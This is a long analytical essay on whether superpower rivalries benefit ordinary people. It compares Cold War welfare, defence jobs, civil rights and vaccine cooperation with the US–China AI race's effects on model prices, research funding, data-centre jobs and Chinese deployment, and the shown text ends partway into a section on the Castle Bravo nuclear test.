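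Inequality rose again in many rich countries from the 1980s, as communism lost its appeal. But the economist Branko Milanovic points out in Social Europe's *Did Socialism Keep Capitalism Equal?* that new technology, globalisation, weaker unions and tax cuts for the rich arrived at about the same time. Milanovic thinks communist pressure contributed to the earlier equality but was already weak by the mid-1970s. That is hard to reconcile with Obinger and Schmitt's finding that welfare competition was strongest in the 1970s.

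### What anti-communism cost workers

Jacobin's *The Cold War Made It Harder for the Left* argues that the Cold War held back social reform by dividing the left and keeping some of its largest parties out of power. It argues from history like that of the French Communists, who won over 28 percent of the vote in November 1946, became the largest party in the National Assembly and joined the coalition government. By May 1947 the prime minister had dismissed them, and Italy's Communists lost their ministries in the same month.

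The American labour movement also suffered. The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 required union leaders to swear that they were not Communists, and in 1949 and 1950 one of the two national union federations expelled 11 unions with roughly a million members. Sant’Anna and Weller cite the historian Ellen Schrecker, who argued that the anti-communist campaigns made unions more docile and less likely to press for higher wages. They also cite work that blames those campaigns for the large role of private employers in American health care. In occupied Japan, the authorities excluded Communists from the unions, and wage bargaining took place firm by firm.

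If strong unions used fear of communism to win higher wages, then a government that weakened its unions in the name of anti-communism was undoing that benefit. This may help explain why West European workers gained more from the rivalry than American ones. Another reason, Sant'Anna and Weller suggest, is that an ocean protected the United States from invasion and made revolution there less plausible.

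Much of the welfare state also had nothing to do with the Cold War. The US Congress created Social Security in 1935 in response to the Depression. The Beveridge Report, the plan behind Britain's post-war welfare state, appeared in 1942, when the Soviet Union was an ally. The Nordic countries had begun building their systems before the Second World War. Even in West Germany, two large parties competed to offer better benefits, and rapid economic growth paid for them.

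The Cold War may still have helped such programmes survive and expand. Conservatives who disliked welfare on principle could accept it as a barrier against communism, and many in Scandinavia did. Moderate socialists there campaigned on their social reforms to win workers away from the Communists.

### Did weapons displace welfare?

A government can't spend the same tax money on both tanks and pensions. In Denmark, Communists warned that Danes would lose their social benefits if the country joined NATO, the American-led military alliance. In 1952, the country's Conservative defence minister devoted an entire radio address to answering this charge.

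Western countries paid for both armies and larger welfare states. Obinger and Schmitt report that social spending in 18 rich countries rose from 10.6 percent of GDP in 1960 to 21.5 percent in 1990, though it might have grown even faster without military spending. Rapid economic growth made it easier to fund both from the late 1950s onwards, because tax revenue rose without higher tax rates.

The choice became harder when military spending jumped. President Lyndon Johnson had started large anti-poverty programmes only a few years before 1968, when he needed a tax increase to help pay for the Vietnam War. In return, Congress made him accept $6 billion in spending cuts.

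Eastern Bloc governments tried to match the West in both weapons and living standards, although their economies were poorer and grew more slowly. In the 1970s the Soviet Union pressed its allies to improve social security, and Poland and East Germany improved theirs to head off unrest. Citizens gained in the short term, but many historians cited by Obinger and Schmitt believe that the combined cost of weapons and higher living standards helped bring the communist governments down.

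### Arms factories as a jobs programme

Arms spending also directly funded workers' wages. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary in the 1960s, complained that the Pentagon's purchasing had become "a gigantic WPA", referring to the agency that employed millions of people on public works during the Depression.

*The Cold War and the U.S. Labor Market* (Kuziemko, Onorato and Naidu, 2026) measures who gained from Cold War military spending. It uses records of military contracts by state from 1951 to 2000 and treats shifts in military priorities as natural experiments. The clearest came after the Korean War, when Eisenhower moved money from tanks and artillery to missiles. The Air Force wanted empty land for testing and sites suited to northern routes to the Soviet Union, so contracts moved from the industrial Midwest to the Mountain West. Florida also gained because Cape Canaveral was a good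 place to launch rockets.

Before the shift, manufacturing employment followed similar paths in the states that would gain and those that would lose. Afterwards, a typical winning state had about 14 percent more manufacturing jobs per resident than a typical losing state, relative to where they had started. The richest tenth's share of income fell by about 1.5 percentage points in the winning state compared with the losing one. Wages also rose, and chief executives' pay at the largest contractors fell relative to the value of their companies.

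In the 1960s, military contracts again raised factory employment and narrowed the income gap. Workers also quit their jobs more often, a sign that they could find others. These gains came mainly from contracts for ordinary production, while research contracts did little for factory jobs or equality. During the build-up that began in the late 1970s, contracts still created factory jobs but no longer reduced inequality. Kuziemko and colleagues found that, over the whole half-century, contracts had narrowed the gap most in states with strong unions, higher minimum wages and similar policies. Unions were declining by the 1980s, and more of the money was going to the South, where the effect had always been weaker.

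Military purchases fell by 6.6 percent of GDP between the early 1950s and the late 1990s. Over the same period, the country lost about 4.3 manufacturing jobs for every 100 people. In one version of the estimate, each percentage point of GDP in purchases supported about 0.12 jobs per 100 people:

6.6 × 0.12 ≈ 0.8 jobs per 100 people

That is 18 percent of the decline. Another calculation, based on percentage changes, gives 29 percent, and Kuziemko and colleagues summarise the two figures as roughly a quarter. They also attribute 8 to 9 percent of the rise in the richest tenth's share of income to the fall in military purchases.

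These national figures are less certain than the comparisons between states, because some jobs may only have moved from one state to another. The economists checked national data since 1940 and found that manufacturing employment rose and fell with defence spending by about as much as the state results imply. But many other things also changed over those decades, including trade and automation.

The draft also improved job prospects for young men who stayed at home, because they faced less competition for work. In the 1950s about a quarter of American men aged 18 to 24 were on active duty at any time, compared with 4 percent in the 1990s. During the peak years of the Korean and Vietnam wars, young men's unemployment rate fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to that of other men. Kuziemko and colleagues estimate that ending the draft in 1973 accounts for about three-quarters of the rise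 in young men's relative unemployment over the next decade. But unemployment figures leave out soldiers, so they would improve even if every conscript would have preferred to stay at home. They also don't reflect deaths in the wars, which numbered about 3 million in Korea alone.

Defence jobs also affected support for war. Between 1951 and 1953, support for the Korean War was about five percentage points higher in states that won many defence contracts than in states that won few. The states with many contracts had not been more supportive in 1950, before the money arrived. Voters who depend on military contracts have a reason to want the rivalry to continue, which can make a conflict harder to end.

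A government could have created similar jobs by buying trains or prefabricated houses. In 1963 Walter Reuther, president of the car workers' union, asked why the country could have full employment for war but not for peace. The answer is largely political. Conservatives who opposed public works would vote for missiles, much as fear of the Soviet Union had persuaded Congress to fund research.

### Segregation and America's image abroad

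In the early 1950s, many American states required black and white children to attend separate schools. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the country's leading civil rights organisation, challenged this in *Brown v. Board of Education*. In December 1952 the US Justice Department sent the Supreme Court a brief supporting the NAACP. According to *Brown as a Cold War Case* (Dudziak, 2004), the department's only stated reason for taking part was that segregation harmed foreign relations.

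The brief argued that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and made even friendly countries doubt America's commitment to democracy. It quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who called discrimination a "source of constant embarrassment" in daily diplomacy. American diplomats had been reporting the same problem. The United States wanted allies in Asia and Africa, where newspapers covered American lynchings and the mistreatment of black and Asian officials visiting the United States.

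In May 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. The government's radio station, Voice of America, broadcast the news around the world, and officials planned screenings in 90 countries of a film showing black and white children going to school together. Every daily newspaper in India put the ruling on its front page. The Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* dismissed it as propaganda.

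The brief is good evidence of why the administration joined the case, or at least of which argument it thought would work. It is weaker evidence of why the judges voted as they did, and their ruling did not mention foreign affairs. Dudziak looked instead at the judges' letters, speeches and travels. When Justice William Douglas visited India in 1950, for example, the first question people asked him was why America tolerated lynching. But the NAACP had been fighting segregation in court since the 1930s, and President Harry Truman had domestic reasons to act, including the votes of black Americans. In *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*, Dudziak (1988) called foreign policy "one critical factor, among others".

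The government needed a better image, and it could get one without integrating many schools. In 1955 the Supreme Court told school districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", which set no deadline. When a white mob and the governor of Arkansas tried to keep nine black students out of a Little Rock high school in 1957, Eisenhower sent troops, and foreign newspapers praised him. Arkansas then passed a law that let officials decide which pupils could change schools, and officials used it to preserve much of the segregation. The Court upheld such laws, but Dudziak found that foreign newspapers that had followed Little Rock closely did not report the decisions. Ten years after *Brown*, only about one in a hundred black children in the South attended school with white children.

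Concern about America's image could also lead officials to silence the country's critics. In 1950 the State Department took away the passport of the singer Paul Robeson, who had condemned American racism on foreign tours. Anti-communists accused many other civil rights activists of disloyalty. Dudziak rejects the claim that the Cold War was good for the movement. The conflict gave activists a powerful argument for limited reform, but it destroyed some of their lives and made more radical demands dangerous.

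Briker and Driver's *Brown and Red* describes segregationist politicians, judges and columnists who said that integration was a communist plot to divide the country and expand central government. Many of them believed it, and the argument helped turn opposition to integration from a Southern cause into a national one. Anti-communism therefore strengthened both sides, and nobody has shown that it sped up civil rights overall. There is better evidence that it gave presidents and diplomats a reason to prefer visible progress.

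### Polio and smallpox

Cooperation between the superpowers also produced two of the period's greatest gains in public health. Polio paralysed or killed thousands of children every year in the early 1950s. The American virologist Albert Sabin had developed an oral vaccine, but it contained weakened live virus and needed a very large trial. The United States was a poor place for one because many American children had already received an earlier, injected vaccine.

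*Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* (Hotez, 2017) describes how the two governments put Albert Sabin in touch with the Soviet virologists Mikhail Chumakov and Anatoli Smorodintsev in 1956. The Soviet scientists visited Sabin's laboratory in Cincinnati, watched by a suspected KGB agent. Within two years Sabin's virus strains had reached the Soviet Union, and Chumakov's laboratory produced the polio vaccine in bulk. The Soviet health minister obstructed the trials, so Chumakov appealed directly to the Kremlin. According to Hotez's earlier *Vaccine Diplomacy* (2014), the scientists tested the vaccine on 10 million children and eventually gave it to 100 million people under 20. A representative of the World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed that the trials were safe, and the United States approved the vaccine in 1961.

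Rivalry affected how quickly other countries adopted the oral polio vaccine. *Die Impfaktion gegen Poliomyelitis in der DDR im Jahr 1960* (Wanke and Bruns, 2022) describes East Germany's 1960 campaign. In the city of Halle, vaccination teams reached 63,328 of 78,085 registered children and young people in three days. Officials told the organisers that the campaign was politically important and that the West was trying to disrupt it. Polio almost disappeared from East Germany within a year, while West Germany did not use the oral vaccine widely until 1962. Competition may have made the East German government work faster. The government also had practical reasons to use the vaccine, since volunteers could give the drops and the country was short of doctors, many of whom had left for the West.

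The campaign against smallpox also depended on both superpowers. The Soviet Union and several allies had left the WHO in 1948. After they returned, the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a worldwide eradication programme in 1958, and his government offered 25 million doses of vaccine. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) shows that the Soviet Union had a direct interest in the plan, because it had eliminated smallpox at home in the 1930s but travellers kept bringing the disease back from neighbouring countries. Worldwide eradication would save it the cost of guarding against smallpox indefinitely.

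Historians disagree about how much the campaign against smallpox achieved before 1967. *Smallpox Eradication* describes eight years of little progress before the WHO began an intensified programme that year, with American support and an American director, D. A. Henderson. Henderson recalled in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that a struggling malaria campaign took a fifth or more of the WHO's money in the 1960s, and that the organisation's head doubted any disease could be eradicated. Bhattacharya and Campani think that American accounts neglect the earlier work of national governments in Asia and Latin America, which reduced the disease, and of negotiators, who built support for a larger effort. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

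National prestige may have made both governments more generous, but rivalry also slowed the work by keeping the Soviet Union out of the WHO for years and placing scientists under suspicion. The polio and smallpox campaigns were possible because each side had something the other lacked. Sabin had a polio vaccine, which the Soviet Union could test on millions of children. Later, Soviet factories supplied much of the smallpox vaccine, while the United States provided money and staff. Neither side gave up a military advantage by helping.

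### When each mechanism worked

Anyone studying another rivalry can check for the same conditions:

- Competition for loyalty improved social policy where citizens saw the rival system as a real alternative and had unions, parties or an open border through which to press their demands. If it is at work elsewhere, officials should mention the rival's living standards when they propose new benefits, and benefits should grow faster when the rival becomes more attractive.
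- Military spending helped ordinary workers when the government bought large quantities of goods that people without degrees could make at home. Its effect on inequality also depended on unions and labour laws. Researchers can compare the share of contracts that goes to production with the share that goes to research, then see whether jobs and wages rise in the places that win the contracts.
- Concern for the country's image led to reform when the government wanted the support of foreigners who could see the injustice, and when a movement at home kept it in the news. Official documents should show that foreign opinion influenced the decision. The test of a real improvement is whether the people affected are better off after foreign reporters have stopped paying attention.
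- Rivals cooperated on health when both expected to gain, each could supply something the other needed, and sharing it gave away little of military value. They also needed political leaders who would overrule obstructive officials. Signs of real cooperation include exchanges of scientists and materials, results that an outside body can check, and a measurable fall in the harm.

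## Has the AI rivalry benefited ordinary people so far?

The clearest public benefit of the AI rivalry so far has come from Chinese models that anyone can download, run and resell cheaply. Unlike the Soviet Union, China sells Americans many things they want.

### What has happened to prices

Companies that build AI into their products usually pay by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. When DeepSeek (2025) released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, it charged $0.55 for every million tokens a customer sent and $2.19 for every million the model wrote. OpenAI was charging $15 and $60 for o1-preview, the closest American equivalent. DeepSeek also let other companies run R1 and sell access to it. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that R1's price therefore could not rise far above the cost of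 renting the hardware.

The News International's *Chinese AI DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%* reports that within weeks OpenAI had cut prices and Google had introduced discounts. Larger cuts came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI launched a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in June and cut its price by 80 percent on 30 July. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's own chart, Luna at its old price would have been worse value than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Anthropic dropped its plan to raise the introductory price of Claude Sonnet 5. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) attributes both companies' decisions to Chinese competition.

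Two weeks before the cut, Chang (2026) reported in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* that OpenAI wanted to counter the gains of both low-cost Chinese models and Claude, made by its American competitor Anthropic.

The table below shows some of these prices in dollars per million tokens. The price of V4 Pro comes from The Decoder's *Deepseek makes its 75 percent discount permanent*, and that of Ergo, an Amazon model, from Paul (2026), *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model*. The last column gives the monthly bill for an imaginary firm that sends 10 million tokens of customer emails and gets back 2 million tokens of summaries.

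| Date | Model | Country | Input | Output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI o1-preview | US | $15.00 | $60.00 | $270.00 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | China | $0.55 | $2.19 | $9.88 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | $0.435 | $0.87 | $6.09 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | US | $5.00 | $30.00 | $110.00 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | US | $1.00 | $6.00 | $22.00 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | $3.00 | $15.00 | $60.00 |
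| 30 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna after the cut | US | $0.20 | $1.20 | $4.40 |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | US | $1.00 | $3.00 | $16.00 |

Real bills would differ, because some models write far more tokens than others for the same job. But the cheapest model for this firm is American, and one of the more expensive ones is Chinese. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 as a leading product and priced it accordingly. A standard set of tests cost $2,437 to run on K3, against $3,443 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $640 on Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker model from Elon Musk's xAI. Investors seem to have seen K3 mainly as a threat to other Chinese labs. Shares in one of them, Zhipu, fell 35 percent in two days, although Taboga warns that other news was moving markets that week.

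Prices have fallen much less for the best models. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-5.6 Sol as for its predecessor. The best models also do more work for each answer, which raises the total cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of getting the highest available score on three tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Firms that always want the best model therefore pay more each year, even though the cost of matching last year's abilities falls sharply.

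### Would American competition have been enough?

Prices were already falling quickly before Chinese labs had much influence. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, $10 for GPT-4 Turbo that November and $5 for GPT-4o in May 2024. Du (2026), who collected these prices in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that the decline sped up in May 2024 and attributes the change to competition. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V2 both came out that month. V2 cost $0.14, and OpenAI released GPT-4o mini at $0.15 soon afterwards. Du's test uses only 60 prices, too few to separate the effects of individual releases.

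Gundlach and colleagues better separate the effects of competition and technical progress by comparing price declines for open-weight models with those across all models. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run, and a fall in its price should mostly reflect better technology. The owner of a closed model can charge a markup, which shrinks when competitors appear. If prices across all models fall faster, shrinking markups may explain the difference.

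Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of about 5.3 a year. Among open-weight models alone, it fell by a factor of 4.6. Better chips lowered costs by about 30 percent a year, which is a factor of 1.43. The rest of the open-weight decline, a factor of 3.2, came from better methods of building and running models:

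3.2 (methods) × 1.43 (chips) × 1.15 (markups) ≈ 5.3

Shrinking markups account for about 9 percent of this fall, measured on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied factors into sums. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they account for 37 percent. Both estimates are so uncertain that the true contribution could be zero.

American companies also compete with one another, so China accounts for only part of even this contribution. But some of the better methods are Chinese. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which greatly reduces computation, and DeepSeek published how it built the model. When an American lab lowers its costs by borrowing such a technique, the calculation attributes the savings to technical progress rather than competition.

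US export controls, a product of the rivalry with China, may have unintentionally made AI cheaper for users everywhere. Taboga cites technical commentary that attributes DeepSeek's efficiency partly to these controls, which forced its engineers to economise on chips. But the controls also make computing power scarce in China. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all.

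Competition among American companies would probably have produced most of the fall in AI prices since 2023 on its own. Chinese labs appear to have sped up the fall for small and mid-sized models, and they gave American companies a stronger reason to publish their own model weights.

### Who keeps the savings?

Dean Baker, writing in CounterPunch in May 2026, expects competition from Chinese companies to pass most of the gains from AI to buyers, as competition did with personal computers. Computers made people much more productive, but competition kept prices down, and Dell, the largest American computer maker, was worth less than $140 billion, under a thirtieth of Nvidia's value. Chinese companies often charge a fifth or a tenth of American prices for AI. Baker adds that a company can run an open model on its own machines without handing over sensitive data.

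Some companies did grow very rich from the personal computer. Microsoft and Intel supplied the software and processors that nearly every manufacturer needed. Taboga similarly expects open models to move profits around the AI industry rather than eliminate them. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheap models increased demand for its chips because people used AI much more.

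Many customers have also kept using more expensive models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar test scores. Yet open models handled less than 30 percent of the tokens in 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch models. Developers may have paid more for reliability, or they may not have wanted to rebuild their software around a new model.

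That reluctance weakened in 2026. The four leading American labs' closed models fell from 62 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in January to 23 percent in July, although their traffic almost tripled because the whole market grew quickly. One start-up, Lindy, moved everything from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

OpenRouter's customers care more about price than most people do. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve economists (2026), cites a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6 percent of American consumers who used AI used open models. Most people use a free chatbot or pay for a monthly subscription, and never see a token price. They benefit when companies pass on their savings, for example through a more generous free service or a cheaper product that uses AI.

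### American open-weight models

Meta and Google were releasing open-weight models before R1 came out, so American companies did not get the idea from DeepSeek. OpenAI joined them in August 2025 with its first open language model since 2019. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (Hindustan Times, 2026) presents it as a rival to both Chinese models and closed American ones.

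Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on seven coding tests. On Amazon's own test of software tasks, Ergo solved 65 percent, against 59 percent for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro and 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task, about 10 percent less than Kimi. But Kimi did better on most of the public tests, sometimes by a wide margin.

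Amazon says its customers wanted more control over their AI. It also earns money when people rent its data centres to run open models, whoever trained them. Chinese competition plausibly influenced the release of Ergo, since Amazon chose Kimi as the model to beat on speed and cost, but Amazon had good reason to release it anyway. The people with most to gain are those who could not or would not use a Chinese model. A hospital, for example, can now run a capable American model on its own computers and keep patients' records in the building.

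### The missing Sputnik money

The closest thing to a Sputnik response was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which came before ChatGPT. The research bill that raised the Los Angeles Times columnist's hopes in 2021 became part of the Act after many changes. The Act subsidised chip factories in the United States and authorised large increases in funding for civilian research. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress decides each year how much to provide.

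The Act authorized $17.8 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2026, but Congress provided $8.75 billion, about 3 percent less than in 2025. Congress also rejected Trump's proposal for a deep cut to the National Institutes of Health and gave the agency $48.7 billion, an increase of less than 1 percent, which was below inflation. Both agencies cancelled large numbers of existing grants during 2025, a disruption that these totals don't fully reflect. The administration proposed keeping the National Science Foundation's funding for AI and quantum computing level while cutting most other fields.

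Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that fully funding the Act would have raised productivity within a few years, and by 0.2 to 0.4 percent after seven years or more. By their estimate, the civilian research alone would have added over $40 billion to output in the best year, more than the research provisions would have cost in a decade. They also found that earlier rounds of deficit cutting fell mostly on military research and largely spared civilian science. Cuts aimed mainly at civilian science could do more damage to growth.

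In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a plan to use the Energy Department's supercomputers and data to build AI tools for scientists. His order compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but a president cannot appropriate money by executive order. Fear of China may have helped protect American science from the deepest proposed cuts, but it has not produced a funding increase like NASA's, whose budget rose sevenfold in the five years after 1961.

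Private investors are paying for most of the American side of the AI rivalry. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that building data centres and their power supply will cost an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with about 2 percent for federal research spending in the 1960s. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together raised their capital spending from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to spend over $800 billion in 2026, which is more than their operating cash flow, so they increasingly depend on loans, leases and outside investors.

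Most of this money buys chips, buildings and electricity supply. The companies also do a lot of research, some of which spreads when rivals copy it, but their shareholders have little reason to pay for basic science that anyone could use. These companies are competing with one another for customers and would probably have built data centres on a huge scale even if China had no AI industry, so we can't assume that China is the cause of the spending.

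A public response has also been lacking in education. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 paid for 1,000 graduate fellowships in its first year and 1,500 in each of the next three. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation offered 1,000 graduate research fellowships, about half the usual number, and it added 500 in June. Trump also set up a task force and a national student competition in April 2025 to promote AI in schools, but Congress has passed nothing comparable to the 1958 law.

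Enrolment in American computer science courses fell in autumn 2026. A student who took up engineering in 1958 could expect missile and aircraft firms to be hiring by graduation. AI labs are now competing to build software that writes code, so a student today may reasonably doubt that there will be many junior programming jobs in four years.

### What the building boom has done for jobs and incomes

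Jason Furman, who was President Barack Obama's chief economic adviser, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and the equipment inside them was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) finds that this raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point. Imports explain most of the difference, because about three-quarters of the money went to producers abroad:

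1.3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.3

The rise in the stock market has added about as much to GDP as the buildings have, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Their spending brings the total gain to about 0.6 percent. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of all shares, so this part of the boom goes first to people who were already well off. It could also disappear if share prices fall.

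Meanwhile, private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, and factory construction fell by 22 percent in a year. AI investment did not cause all of this decline, since CHIPS Act subsidies for chip factories had pushed construction unusually high. But in Furman's simulation, the extra demand from AI investment leads the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates higher, which discourages house building. Carollo and colleagues add that data centres have driven up the price of memory chips and that software has also become more expensive, by enough to raise headline inflation, which increases costs even for people who never use AI.

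Over a longer period, productivity matters more than construction. Output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but companies can raise it for a while by working their existing staff and machines harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a Federal Reserve measure of total factor productivity that removes this effect. That measure grew by just 0.07 percent. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement comes mostly from causes older than generative AI. Furman sees signs of a contribution from AI, but calls them "debatable and not large".

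It is too early to call AI an economic disappointment on this evidence. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that civilian research took years to affect productivity, and companies are still learning how to use the technology. The gains the White House promised may come, but they haven't yet raised most people's incomes.

### Why a data centre is not an arms plant

An aircraft plant in the 1950s needed thousands of machinists and assemblers as long as the Air Force kept ordering bombers. Most of its suppliers' workers were American too.

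Data centres need many workers only during construction. A large site may employ more than a thousand electricians, welders and other builders for a year or two, often at good wages, and then keep a hundred or so technicians and guards. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a medium-sized AI campus costs $8.2 billion. If it had 150 permanent staff, that would be nearly $55 million for each permanent job. About two-thirds of the money goes on computing equipment, and Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced chips in it.

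Local people can still benefit. Some counties collect enough property tax from data centres to pay for better schools or lower taxes on homes, though others give up much of that revenue to attract developers. Electricians who wire data centres can also demand higher pay because they are in short supply, but only until construction ends.

The largest effect on jobs may come from the work AI systems do once they are running. Unlike Cold War bombers, these systems could compete with workers, because developers hope to earn back their investment partly by selling AI that does work people are now paid to do. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's impact on employment has been small and mixed so far, with some evidence of an effect on young workers and in a few narrow occupations.

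### China's factories and hospitals

The United States is focusing mainly on building the most capable models and China on getting AI into use everywhere, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, think China may be years ahead in putting AI to use. China now has more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. It runs 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more. A total of 260 hospitals across nearly every province have installed DeepSeek's models.

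These figures count machines and installations, not benefits. An automated port can unload ships faster, but only wage and price data would show whether dockers or shoppers gained. Klaassen and McDonald also report that AI has shortened power cuts from 10 hours to three seconds, which must refer to particular faults on well-equipped parts of the grid, not the whole country.

The medical evidence needs even more care. Klaassen and McDonald describe Agent Hospital, a project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, as treating thousands of patients a day with 93 percent accuracy. But in the 2024 experiment, both the doctors and the patients were software, and the 93 percent was a score on examination questions about lung diseases. Hospitals in Beijing have since begun using AI for admissions, scans and nursing, and it could do a lot of good in a country that is short of doctors. But the number of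 hospitals that have installed it is little evidence of how well their patients are doing. To show that AI helps, researchers would need to compare waiting times, errors or recoveries in hospitals with and without it.

Much of this deployment would have happened without competition from the United States. Chinese manufacturers had been buying robots for years before the AI rivalry began, because wages were rising and the working-age population was shrinking. American export controls on chips have given the Chinese government another reason to favour cheap models that run on modest hardware, which suit ordinary hospitals and factories well.

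Chinese citizens seem pleased with the results. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. Klaassen and McDonald attribute this to two decades in which digital payments, transport and public services visibly improved daily life. Chinese respondents may also have answered cautiously because their country punishes dissent.

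The same industry supplies the police. In Xinjiang, the authorities used cameras, phone searches and a central data system to pick out Uyghurs and other Muslims for investigation, and they held very large numbers of people in camps. Elsewhere in China, the economist Martin Beraja and his colleagues found in 2023, local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and the purchases appeared to reduce later unrest. The companies that won those contracts also went on to develop more commercial software, so surveillance contracts helped pay for some of the products that Chinese consumers enjoy.

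Beijing built this system mainly to control its own population, so we should not blame the rivalry for it. But Klaassen and McDonald think weak protection for privacy and civil liberties is one reason China can deploy AI so fast. They argue that Western governments should respond by earning public trust through independent testing and protection for workers. If a government copied the Chinese approach to keep up, the rivalry would harm its citizens, whatever benefits it also brought them.

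### Does either government need its people's support?

In the Cold War, ordinary people did best when their government needed something from them. The superpowers needed millions of conscripts and factory workers, whereas leading AI labs need a few thousand highly paid specialists and many chips. China still has about 105 million manufacturing workers, against 13 million in the United States, but it is also installing robots faster than any other country. A large programme to build ships, drones and ammunition would raise demand for labour again, and it would resemble the Cold War contracts much more closely than AI does.

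Governments also improved benefits when they feared that citizens might prefer the other side. American officials are not responding to China this way. They do not cite Chinese living standards to argue for new social programmes, and in July 2025 Trump signed a tax and spending law that the Congressional Budget Office expected to leave about 10 million more Americans without health insurance by 2034. Few American voters see China as a model for their own country, and no major party threatens to copy it.

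That summer, China began paying parents 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three and made the last year of preschool free. But officials were worried about the falling birth rate and weak consumer spending, and would have been even without American AI. There is also no open border, as there once was in Berlin, that would let millions of dissatisfied citizens leave for the rival system.

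The two governments compete for foreign customers. The White House wants allies to adopt American AI, and JPMorganChase describes China as trying to become the preferred supplier across much of the developing world. A clinic in Kenya may therefore get better and cheaper software than if one country dominated the market. In the 1950s, the need for foreign support also put pressure on Washington over segregation at home. But a health ministry choosing an AI supplier will probably ask about price, language and data security, and is unlikely to ask how either country treats its own workers.

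## What did earlier superpower races do to safety?

Many American and Soviet memos, diaries and accident reports from the Cold War are now public, so historians can check whether officials accepted dangers they would have refused with more time.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, Castle Bravo, released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT, a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Within five hours, radioactive fallout was landing on Rongelap Atoll, over 100 miles away. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, American forces evacuated 236 islanders and 28 of their own personnel. The fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that year.

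*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) traces the hurry to August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device that a bomber could carry. The first American thermonuclear device, Mike, had weighed 80,000 pounds and filled a three-storey building. The United States responded with an Emergency Capability Program to produce a usable weapon as soon as possible, and Bravo was its most important test.

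The decision that most affected the islanders was to make "every effort" to avoid evacuating anyone for the Castle tests. The documents don't link this decision to the arms race. Planners had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll before the Mike test in 1952. After the test, they found only about 5 percent of Mike's debris and concluded that very large explosions threw most of it into the stratosphere, where it would stay until it was nearly harmless. That conclusion and shrinking military budgets led them to try to avoid evacuations for Castle.

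The planners of the Bravo nuclear test added safety margins. They allowed for 12 hours of fallout instead of six, counted smaller particles and widened the danger zone. But these margins did not cover their assumption that the dangerous debris would come from a column 15 miles wide. Bravo's cloud was about 100 miles wide, and heavy grains of coral fell out of it.

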